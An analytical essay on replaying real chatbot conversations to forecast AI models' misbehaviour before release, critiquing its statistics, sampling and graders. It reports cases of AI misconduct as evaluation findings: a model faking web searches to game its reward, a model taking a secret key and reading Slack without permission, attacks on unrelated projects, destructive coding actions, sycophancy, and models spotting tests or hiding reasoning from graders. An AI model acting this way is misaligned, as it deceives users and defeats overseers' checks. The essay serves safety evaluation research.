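Besides estimating rates, replay is supposed to find faults that nobody has thought of. In the study's one example, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web, so the user might believe it had looked something up. Williams and colleagues call this calculator hacking and class it as a form of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted.

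The researchers say it was the only significant new kind of misalignment they know of in ChatGPT conversations with these models. They later simulated GPT-5.1's release, and their automated audit of the replies found the behaviour. They conclude that replay would have revealed it before release.

This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of the audit's sensitivity, the share of new faults it would find. The researchers already knew the fault existed, the fault was fairly common, and this is only one case. An audit that finds only 5% of faults would have a 5% chance of succeeding in a single trial, so by the usual 5% threshold, one success is compatible with any sensitivity from 5% to 100%.

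The audit's sensitivity matters for another preregistered hypothesis, that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment in more than about 3 of every 100,000 conversations. The audit of its real conversations found none, as predicted. This result is reassuring only if the audit notices any fault that occurs ten times or more, as the researchers assumed.

A better test would plant many different faults, some common and some rare, in otherwise normal replies and count how many the audit finds. Software engineers similarly insert bugs into a program to check their tests.

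Once calculator hacking had its own grader, replay could measure it, but the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, the largest error in that model's forecasts. The forecast implied that the fault would almost disappear, but it became three times as common. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the replay system and the live product, which they believe engineers can fix.

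### Whether models recognise a replay as a test

Williams and colleagues measured how easily models recognise a replay as a test by giving whole conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asking it whether each was real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests. For conventional tests, which included coding tasks, mathematics problems and scenarios that tempt a model to scheme or cheat, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%.

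The copy seemed to rely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or looking for help with schoolwork.

The researchers also searched the tested model's reasoning for "metagaming", or thinking about how someone will grade or monitor the work. They found it in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replayed ones. In the conventional tests, the rate ranged from 0.84% to 76%.

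Replay did very well in this comparison, which is not very surprising because almost everything in a replayed conversation is real. GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own conversations, whereas a new model tested before release has to continue an older model's. The conventional tests also left out OpenAI's failure set, which consists of real conversations too and probably looks just as natural as the replayed ones. If it does, replay's advantage comes from using real conversations and has little to do with sampling them at random.

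Real tasks can still look artificial if the surrounding system is different. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, describes an experiment in which outside testers reran real tasks inside a testing framework and asked models to pick out the genuine originals. Mythos Preview was right 78% of the time and the older Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time, while guessing would presumably give 50%. GPT-6 Astra was suspicious in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, which also suggests that replayed tasks can look artificial. Outside testers at Apollo Research, who used invented scenarios, found such suspicions in 41 to 51% of Astra's runs, so the replay still aroused suspicion much less often than their tests did.

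### The forecasts for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6

OpenAI now uses replay in some of its release decisions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, published in July 2026, OpenAI predicted about as much disallowed content overall as with GPT-5.5. It predicted only two statistically significant changes. Inadequate replies on mental health would fall by roughly 40%, from 0.03% of replies to 0.02%, and disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07%.

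The test worked as a regression test should, because it detected a specific deterioration before release. OpenAI noted the increase, said the rate was still low, and judged that the model met its safety bar. The increase amounts to about 20,000 more bad replies per hundred million. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the replies are and what the filters stop. OpenAI does not say what rate would make a model fail.

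There is some reason to doubt the forecast itself, since replay had been wrong about sexual content three times in a row. OpenAI had since improved the system. When it replayed GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2, and most of the larger errors were in rare categories, where chance alone could explain them. This checks the replay system but not the forecasts, which can also be wrong if people use the new model differently. Checking the forecasts for GPT-5.5 would have been a proper test, but the changes to the system had ruled that out.

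On the failure set, GPT-5.6 performed much like its predecessors except on gore, where it did worse. Replay did not show a significant change in gore. The two results are compatible, since a model can get worse at handling the hardest requests for gore without producing noticeably more of it in everyday use.

In September, OpenAI published a different kind of forecast for GPT-6 Astra. It was based on the simulation of OpenAI employees' coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Misbehaviour counted as serious if a reasonable user would probably not expect it and would strongly object to it. In one case, the user had asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret key from a running service's settings and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, without asking permission.

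Flags for minor misbehaviour also fell, from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%. However, Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials such as passwords and keys, a regression that an overall count would have hidden. OpenAI describes the simulation mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because outside customers give the model different work.

The model-safety section of the Astra card contains failure-set results for ordinary chat but no forecast of rates. The corresponding sections of OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), and its addendum on GPT-6.1 Terra contain no chat forecast either. OpenAI wrote in July that it was still expanding its use of the technique. It may be making chat forecasts without publishing them, in which case outsiders cannot compare them with what happened.

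### Anthropic's tests on real conversations

Anthropic's published replays mostly test whether a new model can recover from an old model's mistakes, so they produce no forecasts to check later. They can still be compared with the company's other tests.

Opus 4.5's score of 91% on the conversations about suicide and self-harm is a correction. *Protecting the Wellbeing of Our Users* (2025), another website's summary of Anthropic's post, reproduces a note that the score was changed from 70% on 3 February. (The note gives the year as 2025, but the post dates from December 2025, so the correct year must be 2026.) At 70%, Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, would have ranked slightly below the smaller Sonnet 4.5, which scored 73%.

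With the corrected figure, the replay ranks the models in the same order as a separate test made up of longer conversations about the same subjects. In that test, Anthropic found appropriate responses in 86% of scenarios for Opus 4.5, 78% for Sonnet 4.5 and 56% for Opus 4.1. The gap between the old and new models is much wider in the replay, where Opus 4.1 scored 36%. Anthropic ran these tests without its system prompt, which contains guidance on sensitive conversations, so users may have received better answers than the models gave in testing.

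The sycophancy results are less consistent. The newer models seldom corrected course in the replay (Opus 4.5 did so in only 10% of cases), yet they did far better than Opus 4.1 in the synthetic audits. Part of the conflict comes from how Anthropic reported the scores. The audit result is a comparison with Opus 4.1, while the replay result is an absolute score, and Anthropic gives no replay score for Opus 4.1. If Opus 4.1 had corrected course in 2% of cases, both tests would show an improvement. Without that figure, the replay can't show whether the newer models are worse at correcting course than Opus 4.1.

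Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a later test that includes the older model. Researchers used automated tools to examine a million conversations and picked out about 38,000 in which people wanted advice about their own lives. A grader found sycophancy in 9% of these and in 25% of those about relationships, where Claude often took the user's side against a partner after hearing only one version of events. Claude was also sycophantic more often when people pushed back, in 18% of conversations compared with 9% of those without pushback.

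Anthropic then invented training scenarios based on these patterns of pushback. It tested the new models by having them continue real conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which earlier models had been sycophantic. On relationship advice, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. In one conversation, a person asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the person objected. Opus 4.7 said the messages themselves were not clingy, but pointed out that the person had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

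Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused the improvement, because many other things had changed between the two models. The result also does not mean that the 25% rate in everyday relationship conversations has halved, since the test used only conversations that had already gone wrong.

Anthropic has also replayed sessions from its coding tool, Claude Code. For the Mythos Preview card, researchers found internal sessions in which a model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or stopping other people's jobs. They cut each session off just before the destructive step and had Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each take one action from there. They used sessions from both models because a model might behave differently in a session that another model had begun.

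Mythos Preview was less destructive in both kinds of session, but the size of the difference depended heavily on which model's sessions the researchers used. The direction of the result is therefore fairly credible, but its exact size is much less so. Even at these points, where a model really had done damage, both models chose a destructive action less than half the time. In a separate test, which used an invented scenario with time pressure and no human to ask, Mythos Preview took destructive actions only 0.3% of the time. The two figures measure different things, because the replay starts only from moments when something had gone wrong.

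### When the tests disagree

In August 2026 OpenAI had to decide whether to release a model after its tests gave conflicting results on self-harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card on updated models for ChatGPT, reports a test in which another model plays a difficult user over a long conversation. The share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% with the previous model to 90.1% with the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of unacceptable replies tripled. On the failure set, where the model writes a single reply to a real conversation, the self-harm score hardly changed (93.7% and 93.4%). Live experiments with users showed no increase in bad replies either. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep monitoring it and investigate the discrepancy.

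All of these results could be correct. The simulated users may have behaved in ways that real people rarely do. The new model may also deteriorate over a long conversation, which a test of single replies would miss. The live experiment should have detected that, but only if it included enough replies. If unacceptable replies on self-harm occur at the rate measured for GPT-5.4, 3.7 per 100,000, reliably detecting a tripling would take about 210,000 graded replies from each model, by the same calculation as for replay. OpenAI does not give the experiment's size alongside the result, so "no increase" could mean that the model was safe or that the experiment was too small.

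The result also depends on which earlier model the new one is compared with. The August model scored worse than the model it replaced but better than the one in use in May, which scored 85.2% on the same simulated conversations.

GPT-6 Astra's results conflict even more sharply. In the replay of ordinary coding work, it misbehaved less than its predecessor. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put it in simulated cybersecurity challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be available by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked software projects unrelated to the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited its use more explicitly. Astra often considered that the situation might be simulated, so it is unclear whether it would do the same in reality. But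 a sample of employees' everyday tasks could hardly have revealed this behaviour, because it contains few such situations.

When a synthetic test indicates a fault that replay does not show, a company should first work out whether the fault is common enough for replay to measure. If the fault should appear hundreds of times in a random sample but does not appear, the synthetic test is probably unrealistic. If the fault is rare and severe, a clean replay is not a reason to dismiss the synthetic result. Williams and colleagues recommend keeping conventional tests for such risks, and suggest that future replays could sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct the estimated rates for the oversampling.

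Stored conversations can also help settle the disagreement. In the self-harm case, OpenAI could search its logs for long conversations like those that went badly in the simulation, and have the old and new models each continue them from several points. If the new model did worse there too, the simulation would have exposed a real problem. Otherwise, people should read the failed simulations and judge whether anyone would talk to a chatbot that way.

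This takes time, and there is always pressure to release. The company should therefore decide before testing which results will stop a release, and should not dismiss an alarming result merely because a test on real conversations was reassuring. A few weeks' delay matters little if the company still doesn't know whether the new model gives worse answers to suicidal people.

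## How the choice of conversations distorts the result

A company with access to all its users' conversations still has to decide which ones to test, how old they may be and how to grade the replies. Each decision can make a new model look safer or more dangerous than it is, and some of the errors are large enough to make a worse model look better.

### Choosing conversations because they went badly

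Suppose a model always fails on 500 prompts and fails 1% of the time on another 50,000. A developer runs all 50,500 prompts once and keeps the failures as a test set. The test set contains the first 500 prompts and about 500 of the others, or about 1,000 in all.

The developer then reruns the same model on those 1,000 prompts. The first 500 fail again, but only 5 of the other 500 (1%) do, for a total of 505. Failures seem to have almost halved, although the model hasn't changed.

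This is regression to the mean: cases picked for an extreme result tend to be less extreme the next time, because luck helped to make them extreme. If p is the chance that the model fails on a given prompt, the expected share of failures on the second run is

Σp² / Σp

where both sums cover every prompt in the original pool. Here Σp is 1,000 and Σp² is 500 + 50,000 × 0.0001, or 505. The ratio equals 1 only if every prompt fails either always or never.

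The effect occurs in real tests. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of very hard questions, accepted a question with an exact answer only if every model in a preliminary check got it wrong. For multiple-choice questions, at most one model could guess correctly. Later runs still produced some correct answers, which the paper attributes to randomness in the models and lucky guesses.

The remedy is to run both models again on the chosen prompts and ignore the results used to select them. In the example, the old model would then fail about 505 times, and so would an equally good new one. OpenAI seems to do this for its failure set. The GPT-5.6 card reports scores for the latest versions of earlier models instead of copying the figures published at launch. It also warns against comparing these scores with those in older cards, because the policies, graders and datasets change.

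Scoring both models afresh removes the false improvement, but the test may still miss a real deterioration. If the new model fails 2% of the time on the 50,000 easier prompts instead of 1%, failures in the whole pool rise from 1,000 to 1,500. On the failure set, they rise only from 505 to 510, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Requiring a prompt to fail twice before it enters the set makes this worse, because it would exclude nearly all the occasional failures, which make up half of the old model's bad replies in the pool.

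### Tests built from one model's failures

Fresh scoring corrects for luck, but not for lasting weaknesses that differ between models. Suppose two models each always fail on 1,000 prompts out of 100,000, and 400 of these prompts are the same. The models are equally safe, but on a set built from the old model's failures, the old model fails 1,000 times and the new one 400 times, every time the test is run. The set leaves out the new model's other 600 failures.

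Researchers debated this problem before chatbots were common. Around 2020, models were scoring so well on tests of language understanding that some researchers began keeping only the examples a reference model got wrong. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argued that a new model could top such a test "by simply producing different errors", and that one could build a test for any imperfect model entirely from its own mistakes. Filtering can also remove every example of a skill that the reference model has mastered, so the test wouldn't show if a later model lost that skill.

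Their position paper included no experiment, but Phang, Chen and colleagues tested the idea on 18 models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They used a filtering program called AFLite, which trains many simple classifiers on a reference model's internal representation of the test examples. It discards the examples that most of these classifiers get right and repeats until few such examples remain. On one dataset, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80 to 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model as the reference, none scored above 45%.

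When the researchers filtered a test with a model and then ranked all 18 models on the remaining examples, the model used as the filter usually fell several places and never rose. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. Some of this variation is probably noise, because the filtered scores were so close that a few examples could change the order. Stronger filters also left more examples on which human annotators had disagreed about the right answer. A failure set for safety could similarly fill up with conversations where reasonable reviewers would disagree about whether the reply was bad.

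Phang and colleagues found similar signs in tests that people had written to fool a model, but they had only a few such tests. The models were also small by current standards, and most classified text instead of writing it.

Newer experiments support the underlying point that successive models fail on different things. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked two versions of Meta's small Llama 3 model 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. The newer version was 1.6 percentage points more accurate. Of the 454 questions that the older version usually got wrong, the newer one did reliably better on 163 and worse on none. Of the 187 that the older version usually got right, the newer one did worse on 105 and better on none. A test set made only of the older version's failures would have included the 163 improvements and missed the 105 declines.

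Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a score near zero has little room to fall. Cacioli also excluded the questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong, which makes changes look more common. But the model still became worse on 105 questions, and the failure set would not show this loss.

Larger commercial models show the same mixture. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran each of 900 questions 50 times on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted a change as reliable if it was statistically significant and moved the pass rate by at least 20 percentage points. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on following detailed instructions rose by 1.9 points, yet 8.3% of the prompts reliably got worse. A test set made up only of prompts that GPT-5.4 always failed would include none of these, because a pass rate of zero can't fall.

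The 50 repetitions were necessary, because when Xu and Wu picked one run per model at random, only 87 of the 202 reliable deteriorations appeared as a change from right to wrong. About half of all the changes from right to wrong were not reliable deteriorations. The percentages do not carry over to safety failures in ordinary chats, because the questions tested knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, and Xu and Wu had chosen tests that were neither too easy nor too hard for these models.

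How much the selection distorts the result depends on which models are used to select the conversations. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a medical-safety test in Japanese, kept only harmful questions that at least two of five model families had refused to answer. The researchers found no systematic advantage for those families over models from outside the five, although this selection should favour them. With only three outside models, they could easily have missed a modest effect. Requiring agreement between different companies' models probably also reduced the bias, because it gives less weight to any one model's quirks. A chat company usually has logs only from its own models, which may share many quirks.

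The same problem may affect Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship advice. If many of the test conversations came from Opus 4.6, the test was harder for that model than for Opus 4.7.

One way to check for this distortion is to also collect the new model's failures and test the old model on them. The new model has no user logs before release, but testers can search for its weaknesses directly. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) reports that methods that adapt their messages to the model's replies found failures in 45%, 19% and 77% of attempts on three tasks, while fixed conversations from existing tests found few or none. Such a search can show that a fault exists, but not how often ordinary users would encounter it.

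A set of hard cases also can't show how well a model does on easy ones. Models detected grammatical errors little better than chance on *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test that used 95% of the candidate sentences that had fooled four or five models in a trial, but only 9% of those that had fooled none. After trying sentences that had fooled at most one model, *M-GATE* concluded that the poor scores came from the selection, not a general inability to spot errors. The second set was selected for being easy, so everyday performance presumably lies between the two results.

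### A history written by another model

Replaying a random sample of conversations avoids selecting them for their failures, but the new model still has to continue conversations that users had with the old one. In machine learning, off-policy evaluation means judging one policy (a rule for choosing what to do in each situation) from records of what happened under another.

Testing a new model on an old model's conversations is like judging a new doctor with transcripts of an old doctor's appointments. The patient's opening complaint is a fair test, but by the tenth exchange the patient is answering the old doctor's questions. If the old doctor never asked about chest pain, the new one has to continue an appointment in which nobody has mentioned it.

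There is a standard correction, which gives each record a weight:

weight = (chance of this history under the new policy) / (chance under the old policy)

Conversations recorded with the old model can be weighted by how likely the new model is to produce them, relative to the old model, but this correction works badly for long texts. If the new model gives each word 90% of the probability that the old model gave it, a 200-word reply has a weight of 0.9²⁰⁰, which is less than one in a billion. The estimate would then depend on the few conversations whose replies the new model was likely to write. Replay therefore leaves the history uncorrected and is accurate only if the two models are similar enough.

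The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) calls tests on fixed dialogues static because the model's reply doesn't influence what comes next, as it does in an interactive test. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TurnFlow*, built an interactive test with a simulated user, and one of its scenarios shows why this difference matters. A beginner asks for help with a spreadsheet that tracks stock, keeps adding requirements such as barcode scanning, several locations and demand forecasting, and finally asks for a timeline to build it all within a couple of months. The model should reply that this has become a large software project and the deadline is unrealistic.

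A static replay of such a conversation keeps the old model's replies, which can make the new model look worse or better than it is. If the old model accepted every addition, the new one has to contradict those replies, though it might have objected much earlier if it had handled the whole conversation. The new model could also just repeat a warning that the old one had already given.

Some test designers run both kinds of test and report the results separately. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), a platform for testing programs that decide which model should answer each message, has one track with 3,996 recorded conversations and another with live simulated users.

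The choice of conversations can change which model looks best. *Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) studied four programs that answer questions about a passage of text. The usual test took recorded conversations between two people and gave the program each question together with the human answers to the earlier ones. On this test, GraphFlow scored higher than BERT, 64.9 against 63.2 on a measure of word overlap with the recorded answer. The researchers then had people talk to the programs directly and judge the answers, collecting 1,446 conversations. In these, BERT was right more often, 82.6% of the time against 81.0% for GraphFlow.

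This reversal is weaker evidence than it seems. GraphFlow led in both tests on questions the passage could answer, by 83.2% to 75.9% in the live one. BERT's overall lead therefore came from questions the passage could not answer, where the program should say so. People asked more of these when talking to a program, partly because its mistakes disrupted the conversation. So the fixed history was misleading mainly because it contained the wrong mix of questions.

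Li and colleagues also kept the recorded questions but replaced the human answers with the program's own. In a sample of 100 conversations, 23% of the questions no longer made sense. One recorded question, "How did it fare?", referred to a song that the program had failed to name. This supports stopping a replay after one new reply, as OpenAI does. The error may be smaller in a chat company's replay, because one GPT model's replies are probably much closer to the next model's than the human answers were to the programs' answers.

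The more recent *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much earlier replies matter to current models. The researchers took conversations in which a simulated user had revealed a task bit by bit to one of five models. They kept the user's messages, replaced every earlier reply from the model with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577, but among the tasks with a pass-or-fail result, 50.9% of the failures became passes and 14.7% of the passes became failures.

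Some of the failures that turned into passes would have done so on any second attempt, by regression to the mean. To correct for this, Li and colleagues took 40 conversations in which one of the models had done badly, and compared runs on the edited histories with new runs on the unedited ones. Removing the old replies still raised the score by about 0.36, so those replies had done harm in these cases. In coding tasks, however, removing them usually made the result worse.

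Replacing whole replies with a single word changes a conversation much more than replacing one competent model's replies with another's. Even so, the small average effect and large individual effects suggest that a replay can estimate a rate fairly well while being wrong about many single conversations. A developer shouldn't conclude from one replayed reply that the new model would have hurt or helped that user.

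### Prefixes or the replay system

OpenAI has measured how much the old conversations actually distort its forecasts. Williams and colleagues split the error for GPT-5.4 into two factors, using the notation from earlier:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first factor is the effect of the old prefixes, including the old model's replies and any change in what people asked. The second is the effect of the replay system. The two can partly cancel, so a forecast may be accurate even though both factors are wrong.

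The replay system caused the largest errors. With a perfect replay system, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, so the replay system must account for a factor of at least eight in that error.

This is good evidence that old prefixes don't ruin a forecast when one model closely resembles the next. But it comes from a single update, and Williams and colleagues' bound, a factor of 2.5, is large compared with the changes a regression test is meant to detect. The predicted rise in sexual content with GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, was only 40%. Replay also underestimated emotional reliance by a factor of three, and old prefixes could explain most of that without exceeding the bound. They could plausibly matter here, since people form attachments over many messages, but the bound doesn't show whether they caused the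 underestimate.

Giving both models the same prefixes helps with comparisons, but the new model then has to continue conversations that contain the old model's replies instead of its own. Anthropic dealt with this in its test of destructive actions by using sessions from both models. A company could do the same before release with conversations from staff or volunteers who try the new model, although their requests will differ from the public's. It could also look separately at replies to opening messages, which no earlier reply can distort.

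### Old logs and worn-out tests

People use a chatbot differently over the year, even if the model stays the same, because students have exams, news events prompt new questions, and the company adds tools. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates of misbehaviour and found that the rates typically varied more while one model was in service than they changed when a new model replaced it. The largest variations within one model's service, however, were smaller than the largest changes between models.

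The researchers point out that OpenAI also updated system prompts during these periods, so changes in users' behaviour may explain only part of the variation. Chance probably explains some too. They had about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 from a little over seven weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week. A fault that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations would appear about three times a week, and the count could easily fall from four one week to two the next by chance.

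The researchers sampled conversations from long periods to get broader coverage and some protection against seasonal effects, but they now think the most recent conversations might have been better. For the GPT-5.4 forecast, the prefixes came from 11 December to 31 January, which includes the winter holidays, while the real rates came from 12 to 26 March. Every prefix was therefore at least 40 days older than the conversations used to check the forecast.

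Recent logs are probably the better default for a large service, which collects enough conversations in a week or two. A smaller company may need months of data to see a rare fault. It could still weight recent conversations more heavily, or check whether the old model's fault rate differs between the first and second halves of the period.

A test set also becomes less reliable if developers keep using it. The most obvious case is training on the test conversations, which could happen by accident if the training and test data come from the same source. OpenAI lists information from users among its training sources, and its replays use conversations from people who allow their data to improve models. A company that uses user conversations for both purposes has to record which ones it has set aside for testing.

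Developers can make a test's results misleading without training on it, by using it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose they have 20 equally safe versions, each of which fails 20% of the time, and pick the one with the best score on 1,000 fixed prompts. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. The lowest of the 20 failure rates will typically be almost 1.9 standard deviations below the average, so the chosen version will appear to fail about 17.6% of the time. On new prompts, it would fail about 20% of the time again. This is also regression to the mean, but here the developers have selected a model that did well by chance, instead of prompts on which a model did badly by chance.

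For random-sample replay, the company can draw new conversations for every release. A failure set must be reused to catch old faults, so developers should keep part of it sealed until the final check. If scores improve on the open part but not on the sealed part, they have probably fitted the model to the test. Testing on conversations that were not used in training may not be enough either. Anthropic's training scenarios on relationship advice imitated the pushback it had found in real conversations, so its test on real conversations is weaker evidence about sycophancy that takes another form.

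### When most alarms are false

False alarms increase the number of replies a test needs, and for rare faults they can swamp the real failures. Suppose that a grader catches 90% of bad replies and wrongly flags one good reply in a thousand. In a sample of 100,000 replies, it would produce these results:

| Bad replies in the sample | Bad replies flagged | Good replies flagged | Share of flags that are right |
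|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 270 | 100 | 73% |
| 50 | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |

In the last row, the measured rate is about 21 times the true one. If a new model doubled the number of bad replies from 5 to 10, flags would rise only from 104.5 to 109, a 4% increase that could easily be due to chance.

OpenAI's graders must do much better than this on the rarest categories. The self-harm grader flagged 3.7 of every 100,000 real GPT-5.4 replies, so it wrongly flagged at most that many. But if it wrongly flagged even 2 in 100,000, more than half of its flags were false. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-5.6 card that its labels may be imprecise, especially for rare behaviours.

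False alarms are fairly easy to find because people can read the few dozen replies that the grader flagged, but missed failures are harder to find. If a fault occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies and the grader misses half of those cases, a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 unflagged replies to find one. A second grader with different instructions can narrow the search, though it may miss some of the same failures.

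Checking a forecast against real use does not expose such errors. Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release, so a grader that missed half of all bad replies would have halved both the forecast and the measured rate, and the two would still have matched. Their results show how well replay predicts what the grader will flag later, which is useful only to the extent that the grader is accurate.

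A failure set can also include grader errors. If the developers had built theirs from the flags in the table's last row, the old reply would have been fine in 96% of its conversations. The grader would pass most of those conversations on a second run, which would also look like progress.

Xu and Wu measured how much a change in format alone can look like a regression. They scored the same replies twice, once strictly and once with more tolerance for formatting. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 percentage points and the tolerant one by 0.04, so almost all of the apparent regression came from formatting. Formatting changes are a real fault when a program has to read the output, but a safety grader similarly sensitive to style would raise a false alarm.

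Underestimating deception is the more dangerous mistake. Some of OpenAI's graders look for deception by reading the model's chain of thought, but Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. The measured rate of deception could then fall even if the model deceived people as often as before.

### Which errors cancel

Many of these errors affect the old and new models alike, so they do less harm when a company asks only which model is worse:

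| Source of error | Effect on the estimated rate | Effect on a comparison of two models |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in choosing past failures | A failure set gives no real-world rate | Favours the new model, unless both are scored afresh |
| Lasting weaknesses of the model that supplied the failures | A failure set gives no real-world rate | Favours the other model, even with fresh scoring |
| The old model's replies in the history | Too high or too low | Smaller with shared prefixes, but the old model continues its own text |
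| An unrealistic replay system | Caused OpenAI's largest errors | Mostly cancels if both models are replayed |
| Logs from another season | Too high or too low | Mostly cancels if both models get the same prefixes |
| Training or choosing models on the test set | Too low | Favours the model that developers fitted to the test |
| The same rate of false alarms for both models | Too high | Makes a relative change look smaller |
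| A grader that treats the models' styles differently | Too high or too low | Can reverse the result |

A company can therefore trust a comparison of two models more than an estimate of either model's rate of bad replies, if it runs both on the same recent, randomly chosen prefixes and people check that the grader is equally accurate for both. It still needs the rate to decide whether a deterioration matters, because doubling from one bad reply in a million adds far fewer bad replies than doubling from one in a thousand.

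## Whose conversations are missing

A company can draw test conversations only from those it is allowed and able to use. If the conversations outside that pool are different, a larger sample doesn't make up for their absence. It only makes the results more precise for the conversations in the pool.

### Representative of whom

Whether a sample is representative depends on the population it is meant to represent. A company might want its replay sample to represent the people who use its chatbot now, the people who will use the new model, or the people a bad reply is most likely to harm. In *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability*, an article on public-health research, Chiolero (2026) argues that researchers should name the population they want to learn about, then check whether it differs from their sample in ways that would change the result.

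A random sample of last month's conversations represents current users fairly well. It represents future users less well, because people may bring new tasks to a more capable model. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the forecasts would stay accurate if a model's capabilities suddenly expanded.

A random sample may include the people most at risk in the right proportion and still contain too few of them to tell us much. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is with someone in crisis, and that an update doubles the rate of harmful replies to these people from 1% to 2%. Among 200,000 random prefixes, about 200 come from such conversations, so the number of harmful replies rises from 2 to 4. Using the formula for comparing two rates, we would need about 2,400 replies to people in crisis from each model to detect this change reliably, and a random sample would need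 about 2.4 million prefixes to include that many. This is a good reason to sample risky conversations more heavily, as Williams and colleagues suggest.

The result also depends on whether a sample counts messages or people. If one person sends 100 messages a day and 99 others send one each, about half of all replies go to one person. OpenAI sampled messages for its GPT-5.4 forecast, so its result describes replies, not people. For its study of personal guidance, Anthropic filtered its million conversations for unique users, which left about 639,000. This keeps a few people from dominating the result but gives less weight to heavy users, who may be the most exposed to a fault such as emotional reliance.

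### What OpenAI left out

For their ChatGPT forecasts, Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data. (Whether leaving that setting on amounts to consent is a separate question.) They also left out several other kinds of conversation, and they say that their rates best represent "this filtered slice" of real use. Each exclusion could hide different faults:

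| Left out | What the gap could hide |
|---|---|
| Users who do not allow model improvement | Faults in conversations that people consider too private to share, perhaps about abuse, illness or legal trouble |
| Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT keeps out of the user's history | The same faults, among people who normally share their conversations |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, a version for organisations | Errors that an organisation acts on, or leaks of confidential material |
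| API traffic, in which other companies' programs send messages to the model | Faults in companion apps, tutoring services and other products with their own system prompts, and automated misuse |
| Codex | Destructive or unauthorised actions by a coding agent |
| Conversations with file attachments | Misread medical letters or contracts, and obedience to instructions hidden in a file |
| OpenAI employees' conversations | Probably little, since employees are hardly typical users |

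Some of these exclusions only narrow the claim. Enterprise, the API and Codex are separate products, so a forecast for ChatGPT does not necessarily cover them. OpenAI has simulated Codex separately, but with its own employees' tasks. It left out attachments because its processing system has technical limits, which OpenAI can presumably overcome.

Exclusions that result from users' choices are a bigger problem. People who opt out receive the same new model as everyone else, but better engineering can't add their conversations to the test. Deleted conversations are missing for a similar reason.

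Williams and colleagues do not report how many users opt out or how their conversations differ from the rest. Anthropic does not say whether the million conversations in its study of personal guidance included any from people who had opted out of training. The missing conversations could be more or less risky than average. Some people may opt out because they discuss painful subjects, while others may be careful professionals who mostly want help with spreadsheets.

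### Conversations that users send in

People can also share a particular conversation with Anthropic by rating one of Claude's replies. An advantage is that researchers can read some of these conversations. In the guidance study, they checked a small number of the grader's labels by hand, using feedback conversations that users had allowed them to review.

Conversations that users have rated are far from a random sample, because someone had to notice something about a reply and care enough to rate it. Suppose a model refuses a harmless request 1,000 times and invents a search result 1,000 times. Users might give bad ratings to 2% of the refusals but only 0.1% of the inventions, since most people never discover that a result was invented. The company would then receive 20 bad ratings for refusals and one for an invention, although the two faults are equally common.

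User feedback is also a poor guide to how common sycophancy is, because users sometimes reward it. Anthropic's random sample is a better source. Feedback can also miss cold or dangerous replies to people in distress, who may close the window without leaving any.

### Consent bias in health research

Consent bias is the error that arises when people who allow their data to be used differ from those who do not. Medical researchers have measured it in cases where they had basic information about both groups.

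The best-known case is the Registry of the Canadian Stroke Network, which asked stroke patients in hospitals across Canada for permission to include them. Tu and colleagues reported in 2004 that patients who consented had significantly lower mortality than those who did not, as Zheng, Das and colleagues (2026) recount in *Requirement for written informed consent and selection bias*. The registry's researchers then stopped requiring written consent and used de-identified records to get a more representative sample.

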